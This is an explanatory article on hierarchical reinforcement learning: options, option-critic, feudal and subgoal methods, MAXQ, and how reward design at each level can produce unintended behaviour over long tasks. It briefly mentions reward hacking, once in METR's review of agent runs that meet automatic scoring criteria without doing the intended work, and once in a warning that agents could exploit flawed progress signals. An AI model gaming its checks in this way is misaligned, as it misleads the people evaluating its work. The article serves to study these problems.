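# Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning and the Specification of Behaviour over Long Horizons

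## What is hierarchical reinforcement learning, and why are long tasks hard to specify?

Hierarchical reinforcement learning is a family of machine-learning methods in which an agent makes decisions at more than one timescale. One level of the agent, the manager, chooses a subtask, such as fetching an object from another room. A lower level, the worker, carries it out through many small actions, and then the manager chooses again. The best-known formal account of these multi-step behaviours is the options framework, which dates from the 1990s. *Discovering Temporal Structure* (Klissarov, Bagaria and colleagues, 2025) compares the arrangement to subroutines in programming. A programmer can call a working function without thinking about its internals again, and can combine it with others into programs that would be impractical to write in assembly language.

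Hierarchical methods are of most interest for long tasks, which are difficult for an agent to learn and for a designer to specify. These two difficulties are easy to confuse. A specification here means any statement of what an agent should do and how, whether expressed as a reward, a rule or a preference.

### Reinforcement learning in brief

A reinforcement-learning agent learns by trial and error from a numerical reward. At each step, it observes the state of its environment and takes an action. The environment then moves to a new state, and the agent receives a reward, which may be zero. The agent picks actions according to its policy, which assigns a probability to each action in each state. Training adjusts the policy so that the agent collects more reward.

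For example, a warehouse robot might start at a loading bay 250 moves from a store that holds two red and two blue parcels. It can carry one parcel at a time. The designer wants it to bring all four parcels to the bay (the task), alternate colours (the order), and keep off a patch of wet floor while carrying a parcel (the manner). It may cross the patch when it is carrying nothing. The direct route runs through the patch, and the way round is 20 moves longer. The state consists of the robot's position, what it is holding and which parcels are still in the store. The actions are a move in any of four directions, a lift and a put-down. The whole job takes eight trips, four out and four back, or about 2,000 steps by the direct route.

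The usual mathematical model of such a problem is the Markov decision process. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a function $P(s' \mid s, a)$ that gives the probability of reaching state $s'$ after action $a$ in state $s$, a reward function $R(s, a)$, and a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1. "Markov" means that what happens next depends only on the current state and action, however the agent came to be there. The agent's aim is to maximise its expected return, the discounted sum of rewards:

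$$G = r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots$$

With a discount factor $\gamma$, a reward $t$ steps ahead is multiplied by $\gamma^t$. The horizon is the number of steps in a task, which is about 2,000 for the robot.

### Why a long horizon makes learning harder

Suppose the designer pays a reward of 1 when the fourth parcel reaches the bay, and nothing before that.

After a successful run, the robot has taken about 2,000 actions and has a single number to learn from. Some of those actions mattered, many made no difference, and a few were mistakes that later actions corrected. Working out which earlier actions deserve credit for a later reward is called the credit assignment problem. The agent can solve it only by comparing many runs, and longer runs make it harder to separate the effect of one action from the effects of all the others. Discounting makes the problem worse by shrinking distant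 rewards. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a reward 100 steps away counts for 37% of its value, but a reward 2,000 steps away counts for about two billionths. Raising $\gamma$ to 0.999 increases the latter figure to 13.5%, but the agent must then estimate a sum over a much longer and noisier stretch of future.

Before any of this, the robot has to receive the reward at least once, and an untrained robot moves more or less at random. Finding out which behaviour leads to reward is the exploration problem. Random movement covers distance slowly. In a straight corridor with a wall at its back, an agent that steps forwards or backwards with equal chance needs 62,500 moves on average to get 250 cells away, because the time grows with the square of the distance. The robot would have to make eight trips of that length, with a lift or a put-down in the right place at the end of each, before it received its first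 reward.

### Why a long horizon makes specification harder

Now suppose that learning is no obstacle, and that the robot finds the best possible policy for whatever reward the designer writes down.

The robot can deliver two red and two blue parcels in six colour orders, two of which alternate. If the only reward comes at the end, all six orders earn the same reward in the same number of steps, so the one the robot learns depends on chance in training. The reward also discourages going round the wet patch. Doing so on four loaded trips adds 80 steps, and with $\gamma = 0.999$ the final reward is worth 0.135 at the start of a 2,000-step run but 0.125 at the start of a 2,080-step run. Because of this discount, the best policy is to carry every parcel straight through the water, though nobody asked for it. An agent can complete a 2,000-step task in an enormous number of ways, far more than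 a short task allows, and most of them are ways the designer never pictured.

Rewarding progress along the way is the obvious remedy, but it can teach the robot the wrong behaviour. Suppose the designer adds a reward of 1 each time the robot lifts a parcel and raises the final reward to 10. Ignoring discounting, a robot that does the job collects 14, while one that walks to the store and spends the rest of its 2,000 steps lifting and putting down the same parcel collects 875. Rewarding deliveries instead of lifts prevents this, unless the robot can carry a parcel out of the bay and bring it back in. A penalty for stepping on the wet patch with a parcel causes a different problem. Early in training, a robot that has often been penalised but has never received the delivery reward will learn to leave parcels alone.

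The order is hard to specify for a different reason. After the robot has delivered one red parcel and one blue, the next should match the colour of the first. But the state is the same whether red or blue came first, with one parcel of each colour left in the store. A flat reward, meaning one that depends only on the current state and action, therefore cannot favour red in one case and blue in the other. The designer has to keep some record of past deliveries in the state or somewhere else.

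Agents built on language models run into the same difficulty on a larger scale. In *The Horizon Gap*, Chen, Wang and Qu (2026) surveyed 1,547 papers on long tasks for such agents. They found that, in every part of the literature, a single reward or pass/fail check becomes less informative as the horizon grows, and researchers respond by creating signals for individual steps, both to train agents and to evaluate them. Chen and colleagues warn that the training and evaluation signals may share assumptions about what counts as progress. An agent that learned to exploit a bad assumption in training would then also look good in the evaluation.

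### What a hierarchy adds

Suppose the robot has a manager and three workers: one that fetches a red parcel, one that fetches a blue parcel, and one that takes whatever the robot is holding to the bay. The manager then makes only eight choices in the run of 2,000 steps.

Hierarchy makes exploration and credit assignment easier. A manager that chooses at random commits the robot to a whole trip at a time, so the robot no longer wanders back and forth in the corridor. Of the $3^8 = 6{,}561$ possible sequences of eight choices, six deliver everything, so a random manager succeeds about once in 1,100 attempts. When it succeeds, it has to assign credit among only eight choices. Klissarov and colleagues list exploration and credit assignment among the main benefits of hierarchy, along with transfer (a worker that can fetch parcels is useful in the next task too) and planning. If each application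 of an agent's model of its environment covers a whole trip, the agent needs fewer applications to plan equally far ahead, so its errors accumulate less.

However, this calculation overstates the advantage of hierarchy because it assumes that the workers are already trained and are the right ones for the task. If the agent has to discover its own subtasks, that takes computation and possibly more experience, and the agent may or may not save as much on later tasks. A division that fits the problem badly can slow learning or rule out the best behaviour. In the overview's example, a ready-made skill for opening doors saves a robot a great deal of effort until it meets a stuck door that needs an unusual push and jiggle.

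A hierarchy lets a designer state requirements at levels between the whole task and the single step. The task reward, the reward for the job as a whole, can stay as it was. The required order becomes a condition on the manager's choices, which form a list short enough for a person to read: fetch red, deliver, fetch blue, deliver, and so on. The requirement about how the robot carries parcels applies to the delivering worker. Only that worker is active while the robot moves with a parcel, so the designer can penalise it for every step on the wet patch and leave the fetching workers free to cross. The rule no longer needs the qualification "while carrying", because the division into subtasks already contains it.

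Klissarov and colleagues argue that hierarchy could also make behaviour easier to interpret. The forces at a robot's joints mean little to an observer, but a person can follow a sequence such as "reach the stairs" and "descend to the first floor", and can correct the robot at that level. They add that not every hierarchical method produces behaviour that people can interpret. Each extra place to specify behaviour also gives the designer one more reward or rule to get right, and a worker with a badly written reward of its own can do what the parcel-lifting robot did.

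The claim that hierarchy makes long tasks easier to learn and the claim that it makes them easier to specify need separate tests, because either could be true without the other. An agent that finds its own subgoals may learn quickly but divide the task at points a designer wouldn't recognise, leaving the designer nowhere to write "alternate colours". A designer who instead divides the task into fetching and delivering may be able to state the order in one line, but end up with a robot that learns more slowly than a flat agent, which has a single level of decision. Researchers can test the claim about learning by comparing how much reward two agents collect after the same amount of experience. That comparison doesn't settle the claim about specification, because the reward may omit the requirement in question, so somebody has to check the behaviour against what the designer wanted.

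A standard result is that a policy over single actions can always represent the best behaviour in a Markov decision process, so a flat agent can in principle do anything a hierarchical one can. The advantage of hierarchy has to come from needing less experience or computation, and Klissarov and colleagues say that hierarchical agents typically give up some performance to get it. But the result takes the reward as given, so it does not help a designer who is struggling to write the reward.

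### How long are the tasks that AI agents now complete?

The most widely cited measurements come from METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models. METR's "time horizon" measures an agent's ability in units of human working time, whereas the robot's horizon is the number of steps in its task. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), which introduced the measure, defines the 50% time horizon as the time humans typically take to complete tasks that a model completes half the time. To estimate it, METR times skilled people on most of its more than 100 tasks, which come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. It then runs each agent six times on every task, fits a curve of success against human time, and finds the human time at which the curve crosses 50%.

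On 8 May 2026 METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its tracker, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, and noted that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. Naam reports in a critical essay of November 2026, *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, that the same model's time horizon on METR's chart is about four hours at the stricter standard of 80% success.

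These hours measure the difficulty of the task, and agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people. The people METR times are skilled but new to the project, so a two-hour task is closer to two hours of work for a new hire than for somebody who knows the code. An agent's success rate also varies widely between tasks close in length to its 50% horizon. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

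The estimates also depend on how the data are analysed. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) explains that correcting a modelling mistake in early 2026 lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20%. In a forum post, *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reworked the human timings and found that the rate at which horizons double shifts by less than 10% under every variation. However, a systematic error in the timings as large as the usual spread between people would change the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, refitted the results of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and concluded that going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier for an AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

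Agents do worse on everyday work. OpenAI estimated in its November 2026 *Research acceleration* update that its agents completed 46% of its own two-to-four-hour research tasks unaided in October, up from 23% in March. For four-to-eight-hour tasks, the share was 35%. Naam calculates from the same data that the agents reach 80% success only on tasks of about 16 minutes. His figure is rough because it includes his own allowance for ambiguous instructions and faulty tools, but the lower result is consistent with METR's warning that its tasks are cleaner than most paid work.

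Two features of METR's tasks bear directly on hierarchy. First, METR leaves out work that splits trivially into independent pieces. For example, it counts a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times. A typical long task is more like debugging a complex system, where each repair exposes a new fault, so a manager cannot list the subtasks at the start. Second, METR scores its tasks automatically, by fixed criteria. An agent can sometimes satisfy these criteria without doing the work as intended, which researchers call reward hacking. METR therefore searches the runs for signs of it and has several people review the suspicious ones before publishing a figure.

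## How does an agent act and learn through options?

An option is a behaviour that lasts several steps and that a manager can choose as if it were a single action. *Between MDPs and semi-MDPs* (Sutton, Precup and Singh, 1999) defined options as closed-loop policies that an agent follows over a period of time. "Closed-loop" means that the agent keeps reacting to its surroundings while the option runs, rather than following a fixed sequence of moves.

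An option has three parts. The initiation set $I$ contains the states in which the agent may start the option. The policy $\pi$ determines the agent's actions while the option runs. The termination function $\beta(s)$ gives the probability that the option ends when the agent reaches state $s$. The warehouse robot's option for delivering a parcel can start in any state where the robot is holding one. Its policy takes the robot to the loading bay and puts the parcel down, and $\beta$ is 1 when the parcel is on the floor of the bay and 0 otherwise. Termination can also be random. With $\beta = 0.05$ in every state, an option lasts 20 steps on average.

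A single action also counts as an option, one that always ends after one step, so a manager can choose between whole trips and single moves. A designer can write an option's policy by hand, or the agent can learn it from a pseudo-reward, a separate reward for completing the subtask. Sutton and colleagues acknowledged that all their results had precursors, and presented their contribution as a simpler and more general treatment that needed few changes to ordinary reinforcement learning.

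### From steps to decisions

A manager that chooses among options faces a semi-Markov decision process rather than an ordinary Markov decision process, because its choices take different lengths of time. Fetching a parcel might take the robot 250 steps, or 270 if its wheels slip. In a semi-Markov decision process, each choice leads to a new state after a number of steps that may be random. The Markov property holds at the moments of choice, because the current state and the chosen option determine the probabilities of how long the option will last, how much reward it will collect and which exit state it will reach. Between those moments, the robot's next move depends on both its state and the option it is following.

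To choose well, the manager needs to know how good each option is in each state. Write $Q(s,o)$ for the expected return from starting option $o$ in state $s$ and choosing the best options from then on. If the option lasts $k$ steps, collects rewards $r_1$ to $r_k$ and ends in state $s'$, then

$$Q(s,o) = \mathbb{E}\left[r_1 + \gamma r_2 + \dots + \gamma^{k-1} r_k + \gamma^k \max_{o'} Q(s',o')\right].$$

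Suppose an option takes four steps, each with a reward of −1, and the best option in the exit state has a value of 10. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the four rewards add up to $-1 - 0.9 - 0.81 - 0.729 = -3.439$. The exit state contributes $0.9^4 \times 10 = 6.561$, for a total of 3.122. The agent moves its estimate of $Q(s,o)$ part of the way towards this total, since the option may turn out differently next time. An option that took eight steps to reach the same exit state would yield only −1.391, because it would collect four more rewards of −1 and the exit state's value would be discounted over eight steps.

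If every option lasts 20 steps, a task of 1,000 steps becomes 50 decisions. In the simplest form of this learning method, each run passes credit for the final reward back by one decision. A flat agent would therefore need 1,000 successful runs before the reward affected its estimate for the starting state, while the manager would need 50. The discounting stays the same. With $\gamma = 0.999$, each 20-step option multiplies later rewards by 0.980, and 50 of them multiply the final reward by 0.368, as 1,000 single steps would. Options therefore spread credit faster without changing which behaviour earns the most reward, and for the robot that is still taking the route through the water.

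Updating only when an option ends wastes experience, because a 20-step option then provides one lesson. Intra-option learning draws a lesson from every step. After a step, the option either continues or ends, so the value of arriving in state $s'$ while following option $o$ is

$$U(o,s') = \bigl(1-\beta_o(s')\bigr)\,Q(s',o) + \beta_o(s')\max_{o'} Q(s',o').$$

If continuing is worth 6, the best available option is worth 10 and the option ends with probability 0.25, then $U = 0.75 \times 6 + 0.25 \times 10 = 7$. With a reward of −1 for the step and $\gamma = 0.9$, the agent moves its estimate towards $-1 + 0.9 \times 7 = 5.3$. The agent also learns from the same step about every other option whose policy would have taken that action. For example, a robot that drives down the corridor to fetch a red parcel also learns about fetching blue ones. Wan, Naik and Sutton (2021), in *Average-Reward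 Learning and Planning with Options*, extended intra-option learning to agents that maximise their average reward per step instead of a discounted sum, which suits a robot that delivers parcels without end.

### Learning the options from the task reward

So far, the options have been given in advance. *The Option-Critic Architecture* (Bacon, Harb and Precup, 2016) showed how an agent can learn them from the task reward alone. The designer supplies only the number of options. The agent learns their policies and termination functions while learning to choose among them, without subgoals or pseudo-rewards.

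Each policy and termination function has adjustable parameters, such as the weights of a neural network, and the agent changes them in the direction that raises the expected return. Bacon and colleagues proved two theorems that give this direction. When updating an option's policy, the agent makes an action more likely if its value is high. That value includes rewards received after the option ends, which a worker with its own pseudo-reward would ignore.

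For the termination function, the agent compares the value of continuing the current option with the expected value $V(s)$ of choosing afresh. The difference is the option's advantage:

$$A(s,o) = Q(s,o) - V(s).$$

A positive advantage lowers the probability of ending the option in that state, and a negative one raises it. If continuing is worth 6 and choosing again is worth 10, the advantage is −4, so the option becomes more likely to end there. *Temporally Extended Mixture-of-Experts Models* (2026) applies the same rule to a neural network that sends each input through only some of its parts.

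Bacon and colleagues tested option-critic in a small maze of four rooms joined by doorways, where a third of moves failed and sent the agent to a random neighbouring cell. Averaged over 350 runs, the option-critic agent learned the original task about as quickly as two flat agents and recovered faster when the researchers moved the goal after 1,000 episodes. Without being told about the doorways, it learned options that tended to end near them, where a person might well have placed subgoals. On Atari video games, an agent with eight options beat the original DQN, a well-known flat agent, in three of four games. When the researchers allowed only two options in the submarine game Seaquest, one specialised in moving up and the other in moving down. This division is easy for a person to interpret, but it gives a designer little help in stating what the submarine should accomplish.

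Options that an agent learns in this way tend to become shorter. If the manager always picks the best option, $V(s)$ equals the highest $Q(s,o)$, and no option can have a positive advantage. The termination rule can then only raise the probability of ending, so options drift towards lasting a single step. Bacon and colleagues expected this, since single actions are enough to solve any Markov decision process. In the Atari experiments they added 0.01 to the advantage so that an option nearly as good as the best one would continue.

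*When Waiting is not an Option* (2017) introduced a deliberation cost for the same purpose. *Learnings Options End-to-End for Continuous Action Tasks* (2017) interprets this cost as the margin by which a new option must beat the current one to replace it. Either remedy makes options last longer, but the designer has to choose the size of the margin, so the task reward alone no longer determines how long an option should be.

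The hierarchy can also collapse in the opposite direction, with one option taking over the whole task. An option's policy can pick any action in any state, so a single option can represent everything a flat agent could do. Once it performs well everywhere, the manager gains nothing by choosing another, and the others get little practice. The task reward doesn't prevent this, because it is the same whether one option does the whole task or eight share it. Liu and Jing (2026), in *On Semi-Markov Suboptimality in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*, point out that an option that hardly ever ends is almost as hard to learn as the original task, while options that end at nearly every step don't help the manager explore.

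### Committing to an option or reconsidering it

Under the usual arrangement, known as call-and-return, the manager chooses an option and waits for it to end, even if circumstances change in the meantime. Suppose the robot sets off for a red parcel on its first trip, when either colour would do, and skids to a halt beside a blue one. Because it is committed to its option, it still drives on to the red parcel.

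Alternatively, the manager can interrupt an option before it ends. After every step, it compares the value of continuing, $Q(s,o)$, with the value of choosing again, $V(s)$, and switches if $Q(s,o) < V(s)$. If the values are accurate, one switch raises the expected return even if the manager runs every later option to its end, and further switches can raise it again. Sutton and colleagues included interruption in their 1999 framework, and option-critic's termination rule is a gradual version of it.

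Commitment is still useful during training. A manager that picked a random option at every step would send the robot back to wandering up and down the corridor. Workers also learn more easily from complete attempts at their subtasks than from attempts that other workers keep interrupting. The review *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) describes how Harutyunyan and colleagues addressed the trade-off between the efficiency of long options and the flexibility of short ones. They let the agent follow one termination rule while it learned about another, and found benefits in learning short options from the experience of longer ones.

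Liu and Jing distinguish two losses that committing to an option can cause. The first occurs when the agent finishes an option even though a better one has become available. The second occurs in training, where a manager that learns each option's value assuming it must finish the option may avoid options that would be excellent if it could stop them early.

Their gridworld example shows both losses. An agent must get from cell (4,0) to cell (0,8), around an obstacle, with a penalty of 1 per step and no discounting. The route through the left corridor takes 12 steps, and the route through the right corridor takes 14. The manager picks a subgoal exactly five cells away, and the worker takes the shortest path to it. Whenever the agent enters the corner cell at the start of either corridor, it has a 50% chance of an extra jump that carries no penalty. The jump covers two cells in the left corridor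 and eight in the right, where it takes the agent to the far end.

| How the manager learned its choices | Return if it commits | Return if it reconsiders at every step |
|---|---|---|
| Expecting to commit | −12 | −11 |
| Expecting to reconsider | −14 | −8 |

The manager that plans to commit to each subgoal goes left and sets its first subgoal one cell past the corner. If the jump carries the agent two cells past the corner, the worker walks back to the subgoal and loses the gain, so the journey takes 12 steps with or without the longer jump. If the same manager reconsiders at every step, it keeps the gain, and the journey takes 10 steps half the time and 12 otherwise, for an average of 11.

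The manager that expects to reconsider goes right. The agent reaches the corner in one step, and half the time it jumps to the far end, five steps from the goal. If the jump fails, the agent steps out of the corner and back in to try again, which takes two steps. It needs one retry on average, so the expected journey is $1 + 2 + 5 = 8$ steps. If this manager has to commit, its first subgoal is halfway along the corridor. An agent that jumps to the far end has to walk back to that subgoal, and the journey takes 14 steps with or without the jump.

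Reconsidering while acting therefore accounts for 1 of the 4 units between −12 and −8, and learning which options to choose when they can be reconsidered accounts for the other 3. Interruption alone cannot recover those 3 here, because the manager trained to commit to its options has learned to avoid the right corridor.

The best agent in this example is also the hardest to follow from its subgoals. While it steps in and out of the corner, its manager alternates between a subgoal far up the corridor and one on the other side of the grid, and the agent moves one cell towards each. The manager is now using subgoals to choose single moves. This would be a problem for a designer who wants to specify the order of the robot's parcels as a rule about the manager's choices. If the robot reconsiders at every step, it may switch from "fetch red" to "fetch blue" in the corridor, before it has fetched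 the red parcel. The rule would have to refer to completed deliveries instead.

### How much reconsidering gains in practice

Liu and Jing tested option-critic in the four-room maze with two kinds of randomness. In one, a move could slip into a neighbouring cell. In the other, the agent could also land anywhere in the maze. They tested each kind at three levels of randomness with either four or eight options, and evaluated ten learned policies in each of the twelve settings.

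They first took agents trained in the usual way, with commitment, and let them reconsider when acting. The average number of steps to the goal fell in all twelve settings. With eight options and a one-in-three chance of slipping, for example, it fell from 28.9 to 23.4.

They then changed the training. The agent still committed to its options while it gathered experience, but the manager updated its values as if it could choose again after every step:

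$$Q(s,o) \leftarrow r + \gamma \max_{o'} Q(s',o').$$

This reduced the average further in all twelve settings, to 16.8 steps in the same example. With four options, the average fell from 41.8 to 16.5, but the earlier figure had a standard deviation of 35.1 across the ten policies, so a few bad policies may account for much of the improvement. An alternative schedule trained the options with commitment, froze them, and then retrained the manager to reconsider. It also beat ordinary training in every setting, but usually by less. Liu and Jing attribute the difference to the frozen options, which had been trained on the situations that the old manager created. Agents that reconsidered from the start of training did worse in the settings where the paper compares their learning curves in detail, which supports commitment during exploration.

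In simulated robotics, the gains varied more between tasks. Liu and Jing took agents in which a manager sets goals for a worker, trained them as usual, and let them reconsider only when acting. The success rate rose from 49.1% to 72.1% on a randomised navigation task for a four-legged robot, and by between two and just over three percentage points on three other tasks. The larger gain on the randomised task is expected, because reconsidering helps most when chance often upsets a plan.

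They also tested agents with learned options on HalfCheetah, a simulated running task. Each agent trained for three million steps, then for another million either kept its learned terminations or reconsidered its option at every step. Reconsidering raised the average return from 2,257 to 2,269 with two options and from 2,111 to 2,268 with eight. The standard deviations across 50 runs were between 500 and 700, so the two-option gain is negligible and the eight-option gain is weak evidence on its own.

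### When reconsidering can make things worse

Liu and Jing prove that, under two conditions, reconsidering at every step gives at least as high an expected return as any other schedule. First, the manager's policy must be optimal for the schedule it learned under, with the other levels' policies held fixed. Second, the hierarchy must either have only two levels or give the manager direct access to every choice the levels below it can make.

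The proof shows that handing the decision back to the manager cannot lower the value, because the manager can choose whatever the lower level would have chosen next, and would choose something else only if it had a higher value under its own reward. Most hierarchical methods in use have two levels and so meet the condition on structure. However, learned managers are rarely optimal, and one with inaccurate values may abandon a good option for a worse one, so the guarantee doesn't strictly apply to the trained agents in the experiments.

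In a deeper hierarchy, the manager may be able to direct the workers only through a middle level with a different reward. Liu and Jing construct a counterexample in which reconsidering from the top then lowers the value of the manager's own task. The same could happen with the warehouse robot. Suppose its top level is rewarded for keeping loaded trips dry, but has to leave the choice of route to a middle level rewarded only for speed. A trolley is blocking the direct route, which runs through water, so the middle level chooses a dry detour. When the robot is halfway round, the trolley moves. If the robot is committed to the detour, it finishes it and stays dry. If the top level reconsiders at every step, the middle level has to choose a route again, and it now sends the robot through the water.

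## What reward does each level receive, and when do the levels conflict?

In the trolley example, the robot ended up in the water because its top level earned reward for dry trips while its middle level earned reward for speed. Option-critic avoids such conflicts by training every level on the task reward. Most other hierarchical methods give the worker its own reward, and Klissarov and colleagues observe that much of the research on learning options consists of finding such rewards. The worker can earn its reward in every subtask, long before the agent first completes the whole task, but it can also do its own job perfectly and still harm the task.

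### Rewarding the worker for following instructions

*Feudal Reinforcement Learning* (Dayan and Hinton, 1993) separates the levels most strictly. It models an agent on a feudal estate, in which each manager sets tasks and rewards for the level below and receives its own from the level above.

The first is reward hiding. A manager rewards the worker for carrying out its instruction, whether or not the instruction was good. If the warehouse robot's manager sends the worker to an empty shelf, the worker earns full reward for getting there. If the worker goes elsewhere and happens to find a red parcel, it earns nothing. The worker can therefore learn to navigate before the agent has delivered any parcels.

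The second principle is information hiding, which means that each level sees only the detail its own choices require. The worker doesn't see what task its manager was given, and the higher manager doesn't see how the levels below carried out its instruction, only whether they succeeded and at what cost.

Dayan and Hinton tested the idea in a 32-by-32-cell maze, which they repeatedly divided into quarters. A manager could order a move to a neighbouring region in one of four directions, or a search for the goal within the current region. Each level learned the length of the path to the region it had to reach, so in effect it received a reward of −1 for every move until it got there. A manager updated its estimates only when the levels below had moved as ordered.

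The feudal agent at first learned more slowly than a flat one, because many of its moves did not carry out any manager's order and so taught the managers nothing. It later learned much faster than the flat agent, and the same pattern appeared after the researchers moved the goal. They had made little effort to tune either agent, so the comparison is rough. They also reported that the trained agent went north from one cell when going south was better, because of where the region boundaries were.

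Dayan and Hinton named two further drawbacks. A worker has to learn to carry out every instruction its manager might give, including useless ones. More seriously, a manager with a coarse view may be unable to solve its problem, because what happens next can depend on the agent's exact position within a region.

Reward hiding can also keep the worker from learning to avoid the wet floor. Suppose the designer penalizes wet steps in the task reward, but the worker earns reward only for reaching the loading bay quickly. Only the manager receives the penalty, so the worker keeps driving through the water. The manager can keep the robot dry only by choosing different subgoals, such as a point beside the patch and then the bay.

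### Subgoals that the manager learns to set

Vezhnevets, Osindero and colleagues (2017), in *FeUdal Networks for Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*, adapted the feudal idea to neural networks. Their manager doesn't name a region. It outputs a direction $g$ in which the state should change over the next $c$ steps, where the network itself learns how to represent the state. In the experiments, $c$ was 10. The worker's pseudo-reward measures how well recent changes in the state match the directions it received:

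$$r^I_t = \frac{1}{c}\sum_{i=1}^{c} \cos\left(s_t - s_{t-i},\; g_{t-i}\right).$$

The cosine is 1 when the state has moved in the requested direction, 0 when it has moved at right angles to it, and −1 when it has moved the opposite way. If the states were positions on a map, a worker that went north-east under a steady instruction to go east would earn 0.71 per step. It would earn the same for covering one cell as for covering ten, because the cosine does not depend on distance. Vezhnevets and colleagues chose directions because a worker can shift the state in a given direction more reliably than it can reach an arbitrary location.

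The manager learns from the task reward alone. When a stretch of $c$ steps leads to a better return than the manager predicted, training turns its goal towards the direction in which the state moved, and away from that direction when the return is worse. The manager could instead be trained by backpropagating the worker's errors, but "FeUdal Networks for Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning" argues that the manager's goals would then lose their meaning and become just internal signals.

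However, they relaxed reward hiding. The worker maximises $R + \alpha R^I$, where $R$ is the task return, $R^I$ is the pseudo-reward return and $\alpha$ is a weight the designer sets. A penalty for wet steps would therefore reach this worker, though the pseudo-reward would outweigh it if $\alpha$ were large enough.

Nachum, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *Data-Efficient Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*, introduced a simpler method called HIRO. Every $c$ steps, the manager requests a change $g_t$ in the observed state, such as "five cells east". The worker loses reward in proportion to its remaining distance from the target:

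$$r_t = -\lVert s_t + g_t - s_{t+1} \rVert.$$

If the robot moves one cell east, it earns −4, and the request becomes "four cells east" so that the target stays in the same place. The worker receives a useful signal from its first step because it doesn't have to wait for a network to learn a representation of the state. The manager receives the task reward, summed over the $c$ steps. HIRO's worker receives none of the task reward. Because it loses reward for distance at every step, it earns more by heading straight for the target than by taking a dry detour, even if the detour would get it there in time.

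*Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Hindsight* (Levy, Platt and Saenko, 2018) develops Hierarchical Actor-Critic for hierarchies of any depth. This method uses the simplest reward. Each level below the top earns 1 when it reaches the subgoal set by the level above and 0 otherwise, and it has a limited number of attempts. The top level keeps the task reward. Researchers also use a version that gives −1 for each step before success and 0 at the subgoal, which *Hierarchical Time-aware Bootstrapping for Off-Policy Subgoal Value Learning* (2026) describes as standard. With discounting, both versions favour the quickest route to the subgoal.

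### Keeping the task reward inside the subtask

Dietterich (2000), in *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with the MAXQ Value Function Decomposition*, took a different approach. In MAXQ, the designer writes the hierarchy by hand. Each subtask has a condition for ending, a list of the actions and smaller subtasks it may use, and a pseudo-reward $\tilde R$ for each state in which it may end. The worker receives this pseudo-reward on top of the task reward it collects along the way. Leaving out discounting, a subtask that lasts $k$ steps and ends in exit state $s'$ gives the worker

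$$r_1 + r_2 + \dots + r_k + \tilde R(s').$$

Dietterich usually set $\tilde R$ to 0 for exit states that counted as success and to a large penalty, such as −100, for the rest.

MAXQ also divides up the value of a decision. Suppose subtask $i$ calls a smaller subtask $a$ in state $s$. Then

$$Q(i,s,a) = V(a,s) + C(i,s,a),$$

where $V(a,s)$ is the task reward the agent expects while $a$ runs, and the completion function $C(i,s,a)$ is the reward it expects for finishing $i$ afterwards.

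In Dietterich's example, a taxi loses 1 for each action and gains 20 for delivering a passenger. The passenger is one cell away and the destination is seven cells beyond. The taxi needs ten actions (one move, a pick-up, seven moves and a put-down), so the state has a value of 20 − 10 = 10. MAXQ computes this value as the sum of −1 for the first move, −1 for the pick-up that completes the subtask "get the passenger", and 12 for the rest of the job. If the passenger had wanted to go somewhere else, only the 12 would change, so the taxi could reuse everything it had learned about getting the passenger.

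| Method | Manager's reward | Worker's reward | Does the worker receive the task reward? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feudal reinforcement learning | Set by the level above; at the top, for reaching the goal | In the maze, −1 per move until it has carried out the order | No |
| FeUdal Networks | Task reward | Task reward plus $\alpha$ times the match with the requested direction | Yes |
| HIRO | Task reward, summed over $c$ steps | Minus the remaining distance to the subgoal | No |
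| Hierarchical Actor-Critic | Task reward at the top; middle levels earn the same as workers | 1 at the subgoal, 0 elsewhere | No |
| MAXQ | Task reward, including what the workers collect | Task reward plus a pseudo-reward for the exit state | Yes |

### Two doors

Even a worker that receives the task reward can conflict with its manager. Suppose a robot has to leave a room and reach a goal outside, and each step gives a reward of −1. The near door is 3 steps from the robot and 10 from the goal, while the far door is 5 steps from the robot and 2 from the goal. The manager can choose "leave the room", and the designer has given both doors a pseudo-reward of 0. The worker takes the near door because −3 is better than −5, so the journey takes 13 steps instead of 7.

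Dietterich introduced two terms for this situation. A policy is recursively optimal if every subtask maximises its own reward, given how the subtasks below it behave. It is hierarchically optimal if no other policy that fits the hierarchy earns more task reward. The 7-step journey is hierarchically optimal, while the 13-step journey is recursively optimal because the worker leaves the room in as few steps as possible and the manager does the best it can from there.

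Adding a bonus of 3 for leaving by the far door corrects the behaviour. The worker now earns $-5 + 3 = -2$ for doing so, which is more than −3. Any bonus above 2 would work, so the designer doesn't need to know the exact distances.

But suppose the goal moves to a point 1 step from the near door and 9 steps from the far one. The worker still collects its bonus at the far door, and the journey takes 14 steps. Without the bonus, the robot would have used the near door and reached the goal in 4 steps. The designer had built an assumption about the goal's position into a subtask meant for leaving a room.

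The bonus would also cause trouble if the manager counted it. Leaving by the far door would appear to take 2 steps instead of 5, and the manager might choose it over a shorter route. Dietterich called this contamination. MAXQ prevents it by learning two completion functions for each subtask. The worker uses one that includes the pseudo-reward to choose its actions, and the manager uses one without it to evaluate the subtask.

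Another repair is to replace "leave the room" with two subtasks, one for each door, and let the manager choose. Dietterich suggested a version in which the designer writes a few copies of a subtask, each with different pseudo-rewards, and the agent learns which to use. He noted that the conflict doesn't arise when a subtask can end in only one state, and that earlier researchers had missed the conflict because they worked with subtasks of that kind. The agent then has more subtasks to learn, so this repair suits a room with two doors better than an open floor with hundreds of possible stopping places.

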